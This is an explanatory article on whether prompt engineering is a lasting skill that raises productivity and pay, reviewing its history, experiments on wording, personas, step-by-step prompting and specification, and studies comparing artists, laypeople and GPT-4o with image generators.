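# Prompt engineering as a skill, and whether it will decide differences in productivity and pay

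## What is prompt engineering, and why might it affect pay?

Prompt engineering, or prompting for short, is the practice of designing and revising instructions for generative AI models. These models are programs that produce new text, images, sound or computer code. ChatGPT, for example, writes text, and Midjourney makes pictures. The instruction, called a prompt, is usually a few words or sentences of ordinary language, sometimes with images or files attached. Since 2022, some writers have argued that prompting well is a new skill, especially in creative work, and that people who master it will get more done and earn more. Others expected the practice to fade within a few years.

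### What a model does with a prompt

A language model continues the text a user supplies. It adds a likely next word or piece of a word, then another that fits everything so far, until it reaches a stopping point. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that first drew wide attention to prompting, to predict what comes next in a very large body of Internet text. Image models work differently inside, but the words of the prompt also steer what they produce. The prompt changes only how the task is presented, according to the definition in the University of Edinburgh's *British Sign Language Glossaries of Curriculum Terms*, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

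Prompting GPT-3 took some getting used to. In *GPT-3*, a web page begun in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern advised users to imagine that a human had already written the text they wanted, and to ask how it would begin. For example, a user who wanted a simple summary of a difficult passage could put the line "My second grader asked me what this passage means" before it, because the likeliest continuation was a plain explanation. Developers have since trained their models to follow direct requests, so users rarely need this technique now.

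A model still produces something when a request leaves a lot open, and fills the gaps with whatever its training makes likely. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford and colleagues, 2021) describes a small version of this problem in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions. One test set contained photographs of pets, and one of its labels was "boxer". Anyone looking at the whole set knows that this means a breed of dog, but a model that receives only the word could just as well match it to an athlete. Adding "a type of pet" to the caption supplied the missing context.

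The same thing happens with an everyday request. Suppose a potter needs text for a web shop and types:

> Write a product description for a mug.

The model has to settle the material, the price, the likely buyer, the length and the tone, and the potter will probably get a paragraph that would suit any mug. A fuller version might run:

> Write a product description of at most 80 words for a hand-thrown stoneware mug that holds 350 ml and costs £32. Most buyers want a wedding present. Mention that the glaze differs from piece to piece and that the mug is dishwasher-safe. Avoid the words "unique" and "perfect". Give me three versions with different openings.

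The potter's wording is ordinary, but it supplies facts and preferences that the model lacked. Supplying them is specification, which means stating the goal, who it is for, the limits and what would count as good.

Image prompts of the early 2020s often relied on prompt modifiers, phrases that users had found would change an image's style or make it look more polished. *Prompting AI Art* (Oppenlaender, Linder and Silvennoinen, 2023) gives a typical example, which asks for a painting of a lighthouse over a sea of blood, then adds the names of two painters and the phrase "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website where illustrators show their work). People wouldn't normally describe a picture to each other that way. Knowing which phrases happen to work on a particular model is different from being able to say exactly what one wants, and much of the early disagreement about prompt engineering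 arose because some people had the first ability in mind and others the second.

### Where the term came from

The practice of prompt engineering is older than its name. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, traces the use of prompts in generative AI to a 2018 paper. The vocabulary was still unsettled in 2020. In the paper that introduced GPT-3, an instruction to translate from English to French was the "task description", and only the word to be translated, "llama", was the "prompt". Later researchers use "prompt" for all the text that goes into the model.

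Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, credit Gwern with the term "prompt engineering", and Oppenlaender and colleagues follow them. But Gwern's page, which has been revised since 2020, introduces the activity as "prompt programming". *The Prompt Report* finds the term's first use in the research literature in the CLIP paper of early 2021. Radford and colleagues put it in quotation marks there and refer to a discussion around GPT-3, so it was evidently already in use. The best guess is that it began among GPT-3's first users in the months after the model's release.

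Those users already thought of it as a skill. Gwern compared it to "coaching a superintelligent cat into learning a new trick", and argued that when people showed off a GPT-3 failure, their prompt was often at fault. With the older GPT-2, Gwern had read 50 to 100 generated poems to find one worth keeping. With GPT-3 and a well-adjusted prompt, about one in five was worth keeping, perhaps one in three. Most of that improvement may well be due to the larger model, since both the model and the prompt changed.

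Image makers took up prompt engineering in 2021, when artists and programmers on Reddit and Twitter began building image generators around CLIP. One of them noticed that adding "unreal engine", the name of a video-game engine, to a prompt gave images a hyperrealistic, three-dimensional look. Others added "in the style of" and an artist's name. Liu and Chilton called the usual procedure "brute-force trial and error". DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought image generation to the general public in 2022, and by mid-2023, according to *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), millions of people were using such services for work or for fun.

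ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought prompting into offices. WorkLife (2023) reported LinkedIn figures showing that the number of member profiles listing ChatGPT, prompt engineering or related skills grew by 55 per cent from January to February 2023 and by 71 per cent from February to March. The Spokesman-Review noted that by November, Google searches for "prompt engineering" had risen by orders of magnitude in a year. These numbers measure interest, and LinkedIn members can add a skill to their profile without taking a test.

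### The argument from wording to wages

Productivity is how much a person produces in a given time at a given quality. An illustrator who finishes four usable book covers a week is twice as productive as one who finishes two of the same quality. A wage premium is the extra pay that workers with a skill earn over otherwise similar workers who lack it. If two copywriters have the same experience and duties, but one earns $55,000 instead of $50,000 because of a skill with AI tools, the premium is 10 per cent.

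A technology complements a skill if it makes the skill more valuable, and substitutes for the skill if it replaces it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares prompting to spreadsheet modelling in the early years of the personal computer. Spreadsheet software was worth more to a firm with someone who could build models in it, and it made that ability more valuable. Software can also substitute for prompting skill. If it turns a beginner's rough request into a good prompt before the image model acts on it, it does part of what an expert would have done. Gwern expected AIs to be, for programmers, "a complement until they are so good they are a substitute".

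The case that prompting skill will decide who earns more rests on four premises.

1. Output depends on wording. This would be false if differently worded prompts gave results of about the same value, or if the differences came down to chance. Chance is a real rival. Liu and Chilton tried nine phrasings of the same keywords on an early image generator, and their two raters found no phrasing that stood out significantly. When they kept the words fixed and changed only the random starting point of the generation, the raters did see significant differences in quality.
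2. People differ in prompting skill, meaning how reliably they get what they want from the same model. This would be false if anyone who can write a clear sentence did about equally well. Oppenlaender and colleagues point out that schools would then have no reason to teach it.
3. The difference lasts. It would not if beginners caught up after a few weeks of practice, or if newer models produced equally good results from careless prompts and careful ones.
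4. Buyers of labour, whether employers or clients, pay for it. They might not if they cannot tell who has the skill, if so many people have it that nobody needs to bid for it, or if the gain goes to the firm as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

Lasting differences in productivity need only the first three. A designer who prompts well could produce twice as much as a colleague, year after year, on the same salary.

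All four are also matters of degree, and a low value for any one of them reduces the overall effect. If good prompting raises the value of AI-assisted work by 20 per cent, but such work accounts for a tenth of what someone produces, total output rises by 2 per cent, a useful gain that would hardly change how people in a profession rank.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* contains a simple model of how skill and technology interact. Let θ be the capacity of the AI model and *s* the skill of the user, both between 0 and 1, and let *x* be the effort that the user puts into the prompt. The quality of the output is

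Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

so quality rises with all three, with diminishing returns, towards a ceiling of 1. Each unit of effort costs *k*, and the user chooses the effort that makes Q − kx as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs), provided that θs is larger than *k*. Putting this back into the first formula gives the quality that the user ends up with:

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

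If *k* = 0.05 and the AI model has a capacity of 0.5, a user with skill 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.80 and a user with skill 1 reaches 0.90. If the model's capacity rises to 1, the same users reach 0.90 and 0.95. Both do better, but the more skilled user's lead halves.

This version of the formula suits tasks with a natural ceiling, such as reproducing a given picture, and it treats skill as fixed, though real users learn. It shows that skill can matter even if better models shrink the advantage it gives, so evidence for one claim does not refute the other. The formula also leaves out pay. How much a client would pay for the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 depends on the work. It would be very little for a birthday card, but perhaps a great deal for a national advertising campaign.

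### Early predictions

Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, was among the first to make the optimistic case to a wide audience, in his 2022 essay for the magazine, "Picture Limitless Creativity at Your Fingertips". That November, in KERA's radio broadcast *Why AI won't put artists out of work* (2022), he argued that artists should embrace image generators and that people would learn new ways of being creative from them.

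*The Prompt Artists* (2023) is a study of prolific users of image models, based on interviews, observation and a survey. Some had developed recognisable styles. Some wrote templates with slots for other people to fill in, or turned glitches in the model into a style, and a few ran image searches on their work to check that it was new. Because the researchers sought out prolific users, their findings cannot show how much more skilled these artists were than an ordinary person with the same software, or whether anyone paid them for their work.

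Newspapers and magazines soon went from calling prompt engineering a skill to calling it a profession. In February 2023, Charlie Warzel published *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century* in *The Atlantic*. The *Washington Post* ran "Tech's hottest new job: AI whisperer" the same month, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023), whom it quoted, noted the article on his blog. In April, Confino and Burton (2023) told *Fortune* readers in *A.I. might not replace you, but a person who uses A.I. could* that AI expertise could land them a new and well-paid job, such as prompt engineer. Warzel's reporting was more sober than his headline. The sixth most popular seller on PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, told him it was a side hustle that had brought in just over 800 euros since September (quoted in Wiktionary's entry for *prompt engineering*).

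The best-known forecast on the other side came before most of this. In an August 2022 interview with Reid Hoffman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I don't think we'll still be doing prompt engineering in five years," as quoted by the blog Saxifrage. Hoffman's investment firm, Greylock, later re-released the interview as *OpenAI's Sam Altman AI for the Next Era*. According to Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, Altman expected people to say what they wanted in ordinary language and refine it in dialogue, and the computer to do the rest.

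Altman's forecast was about a narrow kind of prompt engineering, the trick of adding "one magic word" that transforms the result, and he added that the quality of ideas would always matter. This helps explain his more favorable remarks about prompting. Acar's *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future* quotes him calling it an "amazingly high-leveraged skill", and Outlook Business' *Explained* reports that he later named it as an example of a new job that AI had created. The five years in his forecast end in August 2027.

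Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, published that article in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023. He agreed with Altman that meticulous wording would matter less as AI systems got better at understanding natural language, and he thought AI would take over part of the prompt writer's work. In the passage that Living on the Real World quotes, he says the more enduring skill is problem formulation, which means working out what the problem is and where its limits lie before asking a person or machine to solve it. If Acar is right, any lasting advantage will go to people who understand the work, many of whom were already well paid before they started writing prompts.

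Willison (2023) disagreed, arguing in *In defense of prompt engineering* that the skill would get deeper for many years. In his view, a good prompter needs to communicate clearly, run experiments, keep notes, and resist superstition, because it is easy to get a good result from a prompt and misjudge which part of it worked. He also argued that expertise matters because models change quickly. New versions of a programming language seldom break old programs, but a new model may respond differently to every prompt its users have saved, so somebody has to find out again what works. Oppenlaender and colleagues report, however, that David Holz, the head of Midjourney, responded to the same instability by advising people not to put too much effort into learning to prompt.

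In The Decoder's *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, Logan Kilpatrick, who handled developer relations at OpenAI, called prompting a bug. He saw no difference between prompting and communicating well with people, and thought that special prompts sometimes improved performance by five per cent but would soon not be worth the trouble. He and Willison nearly agree about communication. They disagree about whether the rest of the skill, which is experimenting and knowing a particular model's quirks, will remain large enough to be worth learning.

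Prompting could also remain useful without raising anyone's pay. In one of the four futures that Oppenlaender and colleagues sketch, it becomes an everyday skill that children learn early, as they now learn to use the Internet. People would then prompt all day and get real value from it, but employers would have no more reason to pay extra for it than for being able to use a search engine.

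## How much does the wording of a prompt change the result?

To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers keep the model fixed and write the prompts themselves, so that users' skill doesn't affect the result. Changes to a prompt can be divided into phrasing, technique and specification. Phrasing covers additions like "please", a threat or "You are an expert". Techniques include showing the model solved examples, asking it to think step by step and fixing the layout of the answer. Specification adds facts and requirements, as in the potter's longer prompt.

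### One request, three ways

Suppose a coffee roaster has to announce a price rise. The plain request is "Write an email telling our subscribers that prices are going up." Many people would first try a change of phrasing, or a trick, as critics of prompt engineering like to call it:

> You are a world-class copywriter, and this email is vital to my career. Write an email telling our subscribers that prices are going up.

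The new words contain nothing about the roaster. At most they hint that a routine email won't do. With techniques, the request might become:

> Write an email telling our subscribers that prices are going up. First list the objections they might raise, then draft the email with a subject line and three short paragraphs. Match the style of last spring's email, pasted below.

Now the model has a procedure, a layout and a sample of the firm's style. It still lacks the new price and the date, so it will have to leave blanks or make something up. A specification fills these gaps:

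> Write an email to our 240 subscribers, most of whom have been with us for over two years. From 1 February a 250 g bag goes up from £9 to £10.50, because we are paying more for green coffee. Orders placed before then keep the old price, and anyone can cancel free of charge. Apologise once at most, and don't promise that prices will hold. The email has worked if nobody writes back to ask what they will pay.

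*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends starting from the question "What work am I delegating?" and writing the prompt as a brief.

Technique and information overlap. Using last spring's email as an example is a technique, but the email also contains information about how the firm sounds. Even a role can carry some information, since asking for feedback "like a professor" implies a certain standard. Experiments that change several things at once therefore need careful reading.

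### Politeness and rudeness

Advice to be rude to chatbots is based largely on a small experiment. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8 per cent with very polite prompts and 84.8 per cent with very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50.

Larger tests have found little benefit from being either polite or rude. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Llama models and found that very rude prompts generally did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones. The difference was statistically significant only in a few humanities subjects, and it shrank considerably when the researchers pooled all subjects. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. It averaged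 88.6 per cent with flattering prompts and 88.5 per cent with very polite ones. Individual runs with the very polite prompts ranged from 87.7 to 89.8 per cent, a wider spread than the difference between the two averages.

A later paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), did find clear differences between models. It also describes an older test of ChatGPT 4 with eight levels of politeness, in which accuracy was lowest at level 3 (73.9 per cent) and highest at level 4 (79.1 per cent). Because those levels are adjacent, it is hard to attribute the difference to politeness.

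In 2025, the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania published a series of tests of common prompting advice. The first, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 198 PhD-level science questions. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

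Opening a prompt with "please" rather than "I order" could greatly change the success rate on a single question. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two openings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the largest gaps in the set, but with 100 tries per prompt, they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so a likely explanation is that two answers were nearly tied and a few words changed which one the model gave. Over all 198 questions, the gains and losses cancelled out. The only significant difference was about six points in favour of "please", for the smaller model and on the most lenient of three pass marks.

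So the first premise, that output depends on wording, is true here, but it gives little support to the argument about skill, because nobody could have predicted which question would get a better answer from an order. Someone who asks a question once has no way to know which wording will work best. A firm that runs one prompt thousands of times can test many versions and keep the best, and software can now do this automatically.

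### Expert roles and appeals to effort

Telling a model that it is an expert does little for its factual accuracy. The fourth Wharton report, by Basil and colleagues, is subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy", and Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, list it among several studies whose effects were small and hard to predict. Roles can even reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, worked mostly with small models and found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.6 per cent without a role to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. One small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got the same problem wrong when given the role of a "math"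 expert.

The results are different when writing is judged for quality. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. For each task, the models wrote pairs of texts from nearly identical prompts, and a panel of three language models picked the better text without seeing how the prompts differed. Texts from prompts with an added passage about the importance of doing well won 76.8 per cent of the comparisons, excluding ties. Texts from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent.

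| Task | Win rate with an appeal to effort | Win rate of "world-class" over "skilled" |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 60.8% |
| Reports on technical failures | 80.7% | 55.1% |
| Translation | 61.8% | 54.4% |

A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the words made no difference. For failure reports and translations, the win rate for "world-class" is too close to 50 per cent to rule that out.

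Both sets of findings can be right, because the tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. A multiple-choice science question has one correct answer, and calling the model an expert doesn't add to its knowledge of physics. An essay topic has thousands of acceptable answers of varying thoroughness, and asking the model to try harder makes a thorough one more likely. This also fits the weak results for translation, where the original text already determines most of what the model has to write.

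In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions. Assigning the model a well-matched expert role raised its score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 but lowered its score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.38. Roles improved answers a little when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain when climbing stairs, but made them worse when people wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

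Another drawback of assigning a role is that models follow instructions less strictly. Ji and colleagues took real requests in which users had assigned a role, and ran each with and without it on eight models. The role made most models' answers more expert, though not Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In all eight, strict compliance with checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. One answer improved greatly when the researchers added only "as a data scientist" to a request for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Those four words roughly conveyed the standard the user expected. The new answer included a warning that the usual treatment with fluids could be dangerous after a brain injury, and its score for depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

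The win rates probably overstate what a client would notice. They count how often a text won but don't measure how much better it was. The judges were language models, which tend to favour longer texts, and the appeal to effort added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a failure report. But Zhou and Ackerman found other changes, including deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations, so length probably doesn't explain all of the wins.

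Some prompts included a promise that, if the text won, a sponsor would fund a cause the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Texts written for high-ranked causes won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Texts written for harmful causes did worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against a prompt with no cause. The most effective phrase in these experiments was an appeal to effort, which anyone can copy in a few seconds.

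### Step-by-step instructions, examples and formats

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was the best-known prompting technique of the early 2020s. Researchers call it chain-of-thought prompting because the model writes out its working before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text it continues from, so the model can build on intermediate results.

The second Wharton report measured how much the instruction still helped in 2025. According to Kotrotsos (2026), in *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026*, the instruction improved accuracy by 13.5 per cent on Gemini Flash 2.0 and 11.7 per cent on Sonnet 3.5, which did not reason before answering by default. Among models built to reason first, it improved accuracy by 2.9 per cent on o3-mini and 3.1 per cent on o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 per cent on Gemini Flash 2.5. It also made responses take 20 to 80 per cent longer.

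Step-by-step reasoning still improves answers, but asking for it can add little because a model often reasons this way unasked. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition mathematics questions, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. The step-by-step instruction added 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for only the final answer. But when asked for only the answer, the model still wrote at length on 79 per cent of the questions. When the researchers prevented this by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after a few words, the gain from step-by-step prompting was 16.0 points.

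Solved examples can backfire for a related reason. Ariel and colleagues gave models school mathematics questions, each preceded by five examples that showed answers without working. The models copied the short format. The share of long answers fell from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average. When the models had no room for working, with or without the examples, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Kotrotsos recommends using examples to show the form and tone of a good answer, but no longer to teach a model how to reason.

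Format instructions mainly affect consistency. The standard prompt in the first Wharton report ended by telling the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is...". Without that line, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in most tries did not change significantly. The drop in consistency matters much more to a company whose software processes thousands of answers unread than to someone who reads each one.

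### Supplying what the model lacks

The largest differences come from whether the prompt includes the information the task requires. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) compared complete and incomplete prompts in mathematics, medicine and programming, and the complete ones did better by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points. The range is wide because the effect depends on what the researchers leave out, and no model can solve a sum with a missing number. The models often failed to detect that anything was missing and answered anyway.

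Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, took bare requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" and rewrote them with a checklist covering the model's role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. The rewritten prompts scored 7.50 out of 8 on average, against 5.67 for the bare ones. Programming gained most, rising from 4.67 to 7.83, because "Generate code for user input" doesn't specify a programming language. A third version, in which the model asked up to three questions before answering, scored 6.67. The study is small, and the people who ran the prompts also graded the answers. The checklist mixes phrasing, technique and specification, so the study can't show which of them raised the scores. The bare prompts were also deliberately poor, which makes any improvement look larger.

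*AM-Bench* (2026) separates the kinds of missing information more cleanly, in tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A vague or missing goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask questions. Gaps in the background information mostly raised the cost. Vague or missing constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. This kind of failure is easy to overlook. If the roaster forgets to rule out a promise about future prices, the email may contain one and will still read well.

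*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found the same danger in agents that search for sources and write reports. Leaving one key detail out of the prompt often made the report cover less of what the user needed, while leaving out preferences usually did little damage. The citations stayed as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal that the report answered a slightly different question.

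More detail is not always better, however. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 programming problems for which a less precise description consistently led to better code. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) found that the way people write detailed instructions can lower performance. They had five small models sort 625 software requirements into two classes, and varied only the wording of the class definitions, using 9,000 paraphrases. Measures of grammar and sentence structure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in performance. Judging by the errors they report, performance had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is substantial for definitions that were supposed to mean the same thing.

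Stacked nouns such as "system quality requirements", long words and long lists joined by "and" were associated with worse results. A varied vocabulary made no difference. Much of this matches ordinary advice on clear writing, and similar sentences also slow down human readers. One task and five small models are a narrow basis for general rules, but the result suggests that a good specification leaves out whatever the task doesn't need. Deciding what to leave out takes some knowledge of the task.

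### How consistent are the best models in 2026?

Many of these experiments used models since replaced by much stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) covers the current generation, testing 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that have different names, layouts or clause order. The models tried each question six times.

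The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. On that measure the five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

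The errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2 per cent of single tries wrong. If those errors were independent, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. It does much better because it repeatedly gets the same questions wrong. Among the top 12 models, when a group of four versions contained any error, all the errors were usually in one version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three versions combined.

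The test covers more than phrasing, because the variants also change details of the picture or problem, and one may be harder than the rest. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models should do better on everyday requests. Misread images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On text-only questions, the nine best models got all 16 answers right between 83 and 97 per cent of the time.

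Rewording a question will often correct a mistake by the best model, while repeating the question rarely will. But users have a reason to reword a question only after they notice that the first answer was wrong.

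## Does prompting skill set people apart in creative work?

Differences between people may be larger in creative work than with factual questions, because creative work rarely has a single correct answer to check against. People who can't see what is wrong with a book cover won't know how to ask for a better one. Researchers test for these differences by giving many people the same task and the same model, then comparing the results.

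### What beginners lacked in 2022

Oppenlaender and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in May and June 2022, when few people had tried an image generator. Their participants were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The reported total is 227 participants across three studies, but the 50 people in the last study had also taken part in the second, so there were at most 177 different people.

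In the first study, 52 people rated 20 sets of Midjourney images, half of which a panel of ten had unanimously judged attractive and half unattractive. The participants also rated the 20 prompts behind the images, by imagining the picture each would produce. They could tell the two groups of prompts apart, giving those behind the attractive images an average of 3.87 out of 5 and the others 2.78. But the rating someone gave a prompt only weakly predicted the rating they gave its images (the correlation was 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match).

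In the second study, 125 people each wrote three prompts for artworks that were meant to be as attractive as possible, without seeing the results. Most described a scene vividly, often a landscape, a sunset or an animal. One wrote "Knight holding a sword that shines in the sunlight". Hardly anyone said what kind of picture they wanted, so the knight could have come out as a photograph, a cartoon or an oil painting.

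Experienced users settled this with prompt modifiers that name a medium, a movement or an artist, such as "oil painting" or "in the style of surrealism". They also added quality boosters, such as "8k" or "trending on artstation", which probably work because image models learn from pictures and text on the web, where people had attached these words to polished pictures. A user who knew the conventions of 2022 might have written:

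> Oil painting of a knight holding a sword that shines in the sunlight, in the style of surrealism, 8k, trending on artstation

Only one of the 125 participants clearly used this vocabulary on purpose. She asked for "rainbow tyrannosaurus rex + unreal engine".

In the third study, 50 of these people came back, looked at five images for each of their prompts and tried to improve the wording. They could also list things to keep out of the picture. One person listed "remove watermark", which, taken literally, is an instruction to keep the watermark.

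The researchers themselves compared the 150 pairs of old and new image sets and judged 50 of the new sets better, 77 about the same and 23 worse. They concluded that participants could not significantly improve their images, and that prompt engineering is a skill people have to learn.

The results support a milder conclusion. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, and improvements outnumbered deteriorations by more than two to one after a single revision. But the gains were modest and came mainly from added detail, and about 70 per cent of the revised sets kept the same or a very similar style.

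These people mostly lacked a set of words, which are easy to copy from a list. Enthusiasts were already sharing guides to modifiers. The studies show that people differed in 2022, but they can't show whether the difference would have remained after a week of practice.

### Artists and laypeople with the same generator

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested whether professional artists get more out of an image generator than laypeople do. They recruited 50 artists, who had worked in visual art for 22 years on average, and 49 laypeople with similar education and a similar share of native English speakers. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast image model, and had two minutes to write each prompt of up to 30 words.

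In the copying task, participants saw a picture and tried to get the model to reproduce it as closely as possible. In the creative task, they tried to get a picture as different from the original as possible in both content and look. The researchers made this harder by fixing the prompt's opening words. If the original showed a grey Mini Cooper, for example, the prompt had to begin by asking for a photo of that car. The most successful participants changed the style, hid the required subject or turned it into something else.

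To measure the distance between two images, the researchers used the caption-matching model CLIP. It converts each image into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and images with similar content and style get similar vectors. If *a* is the vector of the original and *b* that of the new image, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This equals 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and gets smaller as they diverge. A high value is good in the copying task and a low one in the creative task.

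The artists did better at both. The researchers also had GPT-4o look at the same pictures and write prompts under the same word limit.

| Comparison | Copying task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|
| Artists against laypeople | Artists better by 0.03 | Artists better by 0.02 |
| GPT-4o against laypeople | GPT-4o better by 0.04 | GPT-4o better by 0.07 |
| GPT-4o against artists | No significant difference | GPT-4o better by 0.05 |

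It is hard to say whether the artists' advantage of 0.03 in copying is large. Whether an artist wrote the prompt explained only about 3 per cent of the variation between attempts at copying, and 1 per cent in the creative task. But the copying scores of laypeople had a standard deviation of only 0.041, so the average artist probably did better than roughly three-quarters of them. The share of variation explained is small because a single attempt depends so much on the picture and on luck. A client would therefore hardly notice the artists' advantage in one image, but might notice it across a hundred.

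The score also doesn't measure how good the images were, and nobody rated them for appeal. In the creative task, a dull image that looks nothing like the original scores well.

On a short, artificial task, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, matched or outperformed people with two decades of experience in art. This is a reason to doubt that people will earn more by writing prompts. However, people still produced the best individual images, and GPT-4o's images were more alike than the artists'.

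### Prompting skill or art training?

The artists had more prompting skill than the laypeople, at least on these tasks. They could have learned it by using AI tools or by making art.

The evidence favours artistic skill over experience with AI as the explanation for the artists' advantage. The artists reported more experience with AI than the laypeople (1.68 against 1.04 on a scale from 0 to 3), but they kept their advantage when the researchers controlled for this. Experience with AI had no reliable effect of its own, though the study could have missed a small effect because it used a crude, self-rated four-point scale.

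The wording of the prompts weakly supports the same conclusion. Artists were somewhat more likely to name a style, and prompts that named a style or described the setting scored higher. Concrete objects, colours and adjectives were riskier because a wrong detail could make the image less like the target. Eisenmann and colleagues also cite older research in which art students did better than other students at visual tasks that involved no drawing. Making pictures for years seems to train people to notice how a picture is composed, and artists have the words to describe what they notice.

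Some of the artists' advantage may be due to greater effort rather than skill. The artists came from the researchers' own professional networks, and 22 per cent of them turned down the €3.75 fee. The laypeople came from a website where people take part in studies for money.

If the artists' advantage is mostly domain expertise put into words, image generators complement a skill that artists already have. A layperson who wanted to catch up would then do better to study composition than prompts. But GPT-4o could also describe pictures, so software may be able to replace this part of the artists' contribution.

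### Ideas, and how many of them

Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to depict. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform. They compared changes in the work of about 5,800 users known to have adopted image generators with changes in the work of users who hadn't.

Adopters posted 50 per cent more works in the month they started using AI. The increase doubled in the following month and then shrank, for an overall gain of 25 per cent. By the sixth month, 3 per cent of views of their work led to someone marking it as a favourite, up from 2 per cent before.

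On average, the adopters' subjects became less novel, although the most unusual ones became somewhat more unusual. The adopters' visual styles also grew more alike. Artists who explored more novel subjects, including some whose earlier work had not been especially original, tended to gain more favourites. Zhou and Lee infer that the important skills are having ideas and filtering the model's output. The link between novel subjects and favourites is only a correlation, and the number of works people publish doesn't measure how well they choose which ones to discard.

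A follow-up study weakens the case that some people have a special talent for working with AI. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 creators until the end of 2023. They treated the subject of each work as a point in space and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed all the points. They counted the works at its corners as the most novel.

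Creators who used AI produced more of these corner works, but only because they produced more works overall. When the researchers adjusted for total output, AI users had on average 2.1 per cent fewer corner works than similar creators without AI. The top fifth of AI users, who contributed most of the novel works, made 4.4 times as many works as the rest.

Novel work also came from a wider group of people. Among creators who later used AI, the top tenth made nearly 35 per cent of the corner works before image generators arrived, but only about 23 per cent by the end of 2023. The top tenth's share stayed above 30 per cent among creators who didn't use AI. The platform caters mainly to hobbyists, so the results may differ for professionals. The measure also ignores quality, so it counts novel subjects whether or not they are worth depicting.

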